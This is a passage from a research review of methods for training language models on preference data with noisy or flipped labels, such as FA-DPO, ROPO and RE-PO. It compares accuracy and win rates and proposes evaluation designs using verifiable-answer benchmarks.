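Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same type of formula that FA-DPO fits, and real errors may not follow it. The formula's length features are the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference, neither of which depends on which response the annotator chose. They can represent a rule such as "labels are often wrong when the responses differ greatly in length", but not a preference for the longer response, which produces errors only when the shorter one is better. If annotators share a preference for length, it could also be one of the first patterns that the language model learns, and the method would then treat length as quality.

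The order of training also affected accuracy. With 20% of HH_Golden's labels flipped, FA-DPO reached up to 98.6% accuracy when the researchers trained the regression first, using what the language model had learned early on. Without that step, accuracy was at most 85.0%, close to ordinary DPO's 83.5%. Early estimates can therefore determine whether the two models correct the label errors or reinforce them.

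The results without added label flips are the best guide to ordinary data. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's accuracy was almost five points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was no better. UltraFeedback's test labels come from AI feedback, so higher accuracy means closer agreement with another model's judgments. All the methods trained on the same pairs. One of them, ROPO, works somewhat like a filter because it gives less weight to highly uncertain examples or discards them, but it is not a consensus filter, which would need several annotators per pair. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, ROPO's accuracy was 54.1%.

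#### Win rates and correct answers

Xu and colleagues' results also show that win rate is a poor substitute for accuracy, because a change in win rate can understate or overstate the loss of accuracy. When they flipped 40% of UltraFeedback's labels, DPO's accuracy fell by 16 points, almost to the level of guessing, while its win rate fell by less than three. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by only five points but its win rate by 53.

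Researchers could measure correctness more directly. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each and verifiable labels for which responses are correct. It also includes 16,038 human preference pairs, so researchers can test whether a reward model predicts what people like, what is correct, or both. They could test a DPO model in the same way, since it also assigns scores to responses.

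Yin and Shi's Donkey study compared filtered and unfiltered data at equal size, and a similar design would suit MultiPref. Researchers could train one model on RGPO's inferred labels and another on the same number of pairs on which annotators agreed most, then test both on questions with verifiable answers. They could also run RE-PO with and without annotator identities. If the identities help preserve correct minority judgments, the two runs should differ most on factual questions that most annotators get wrong.
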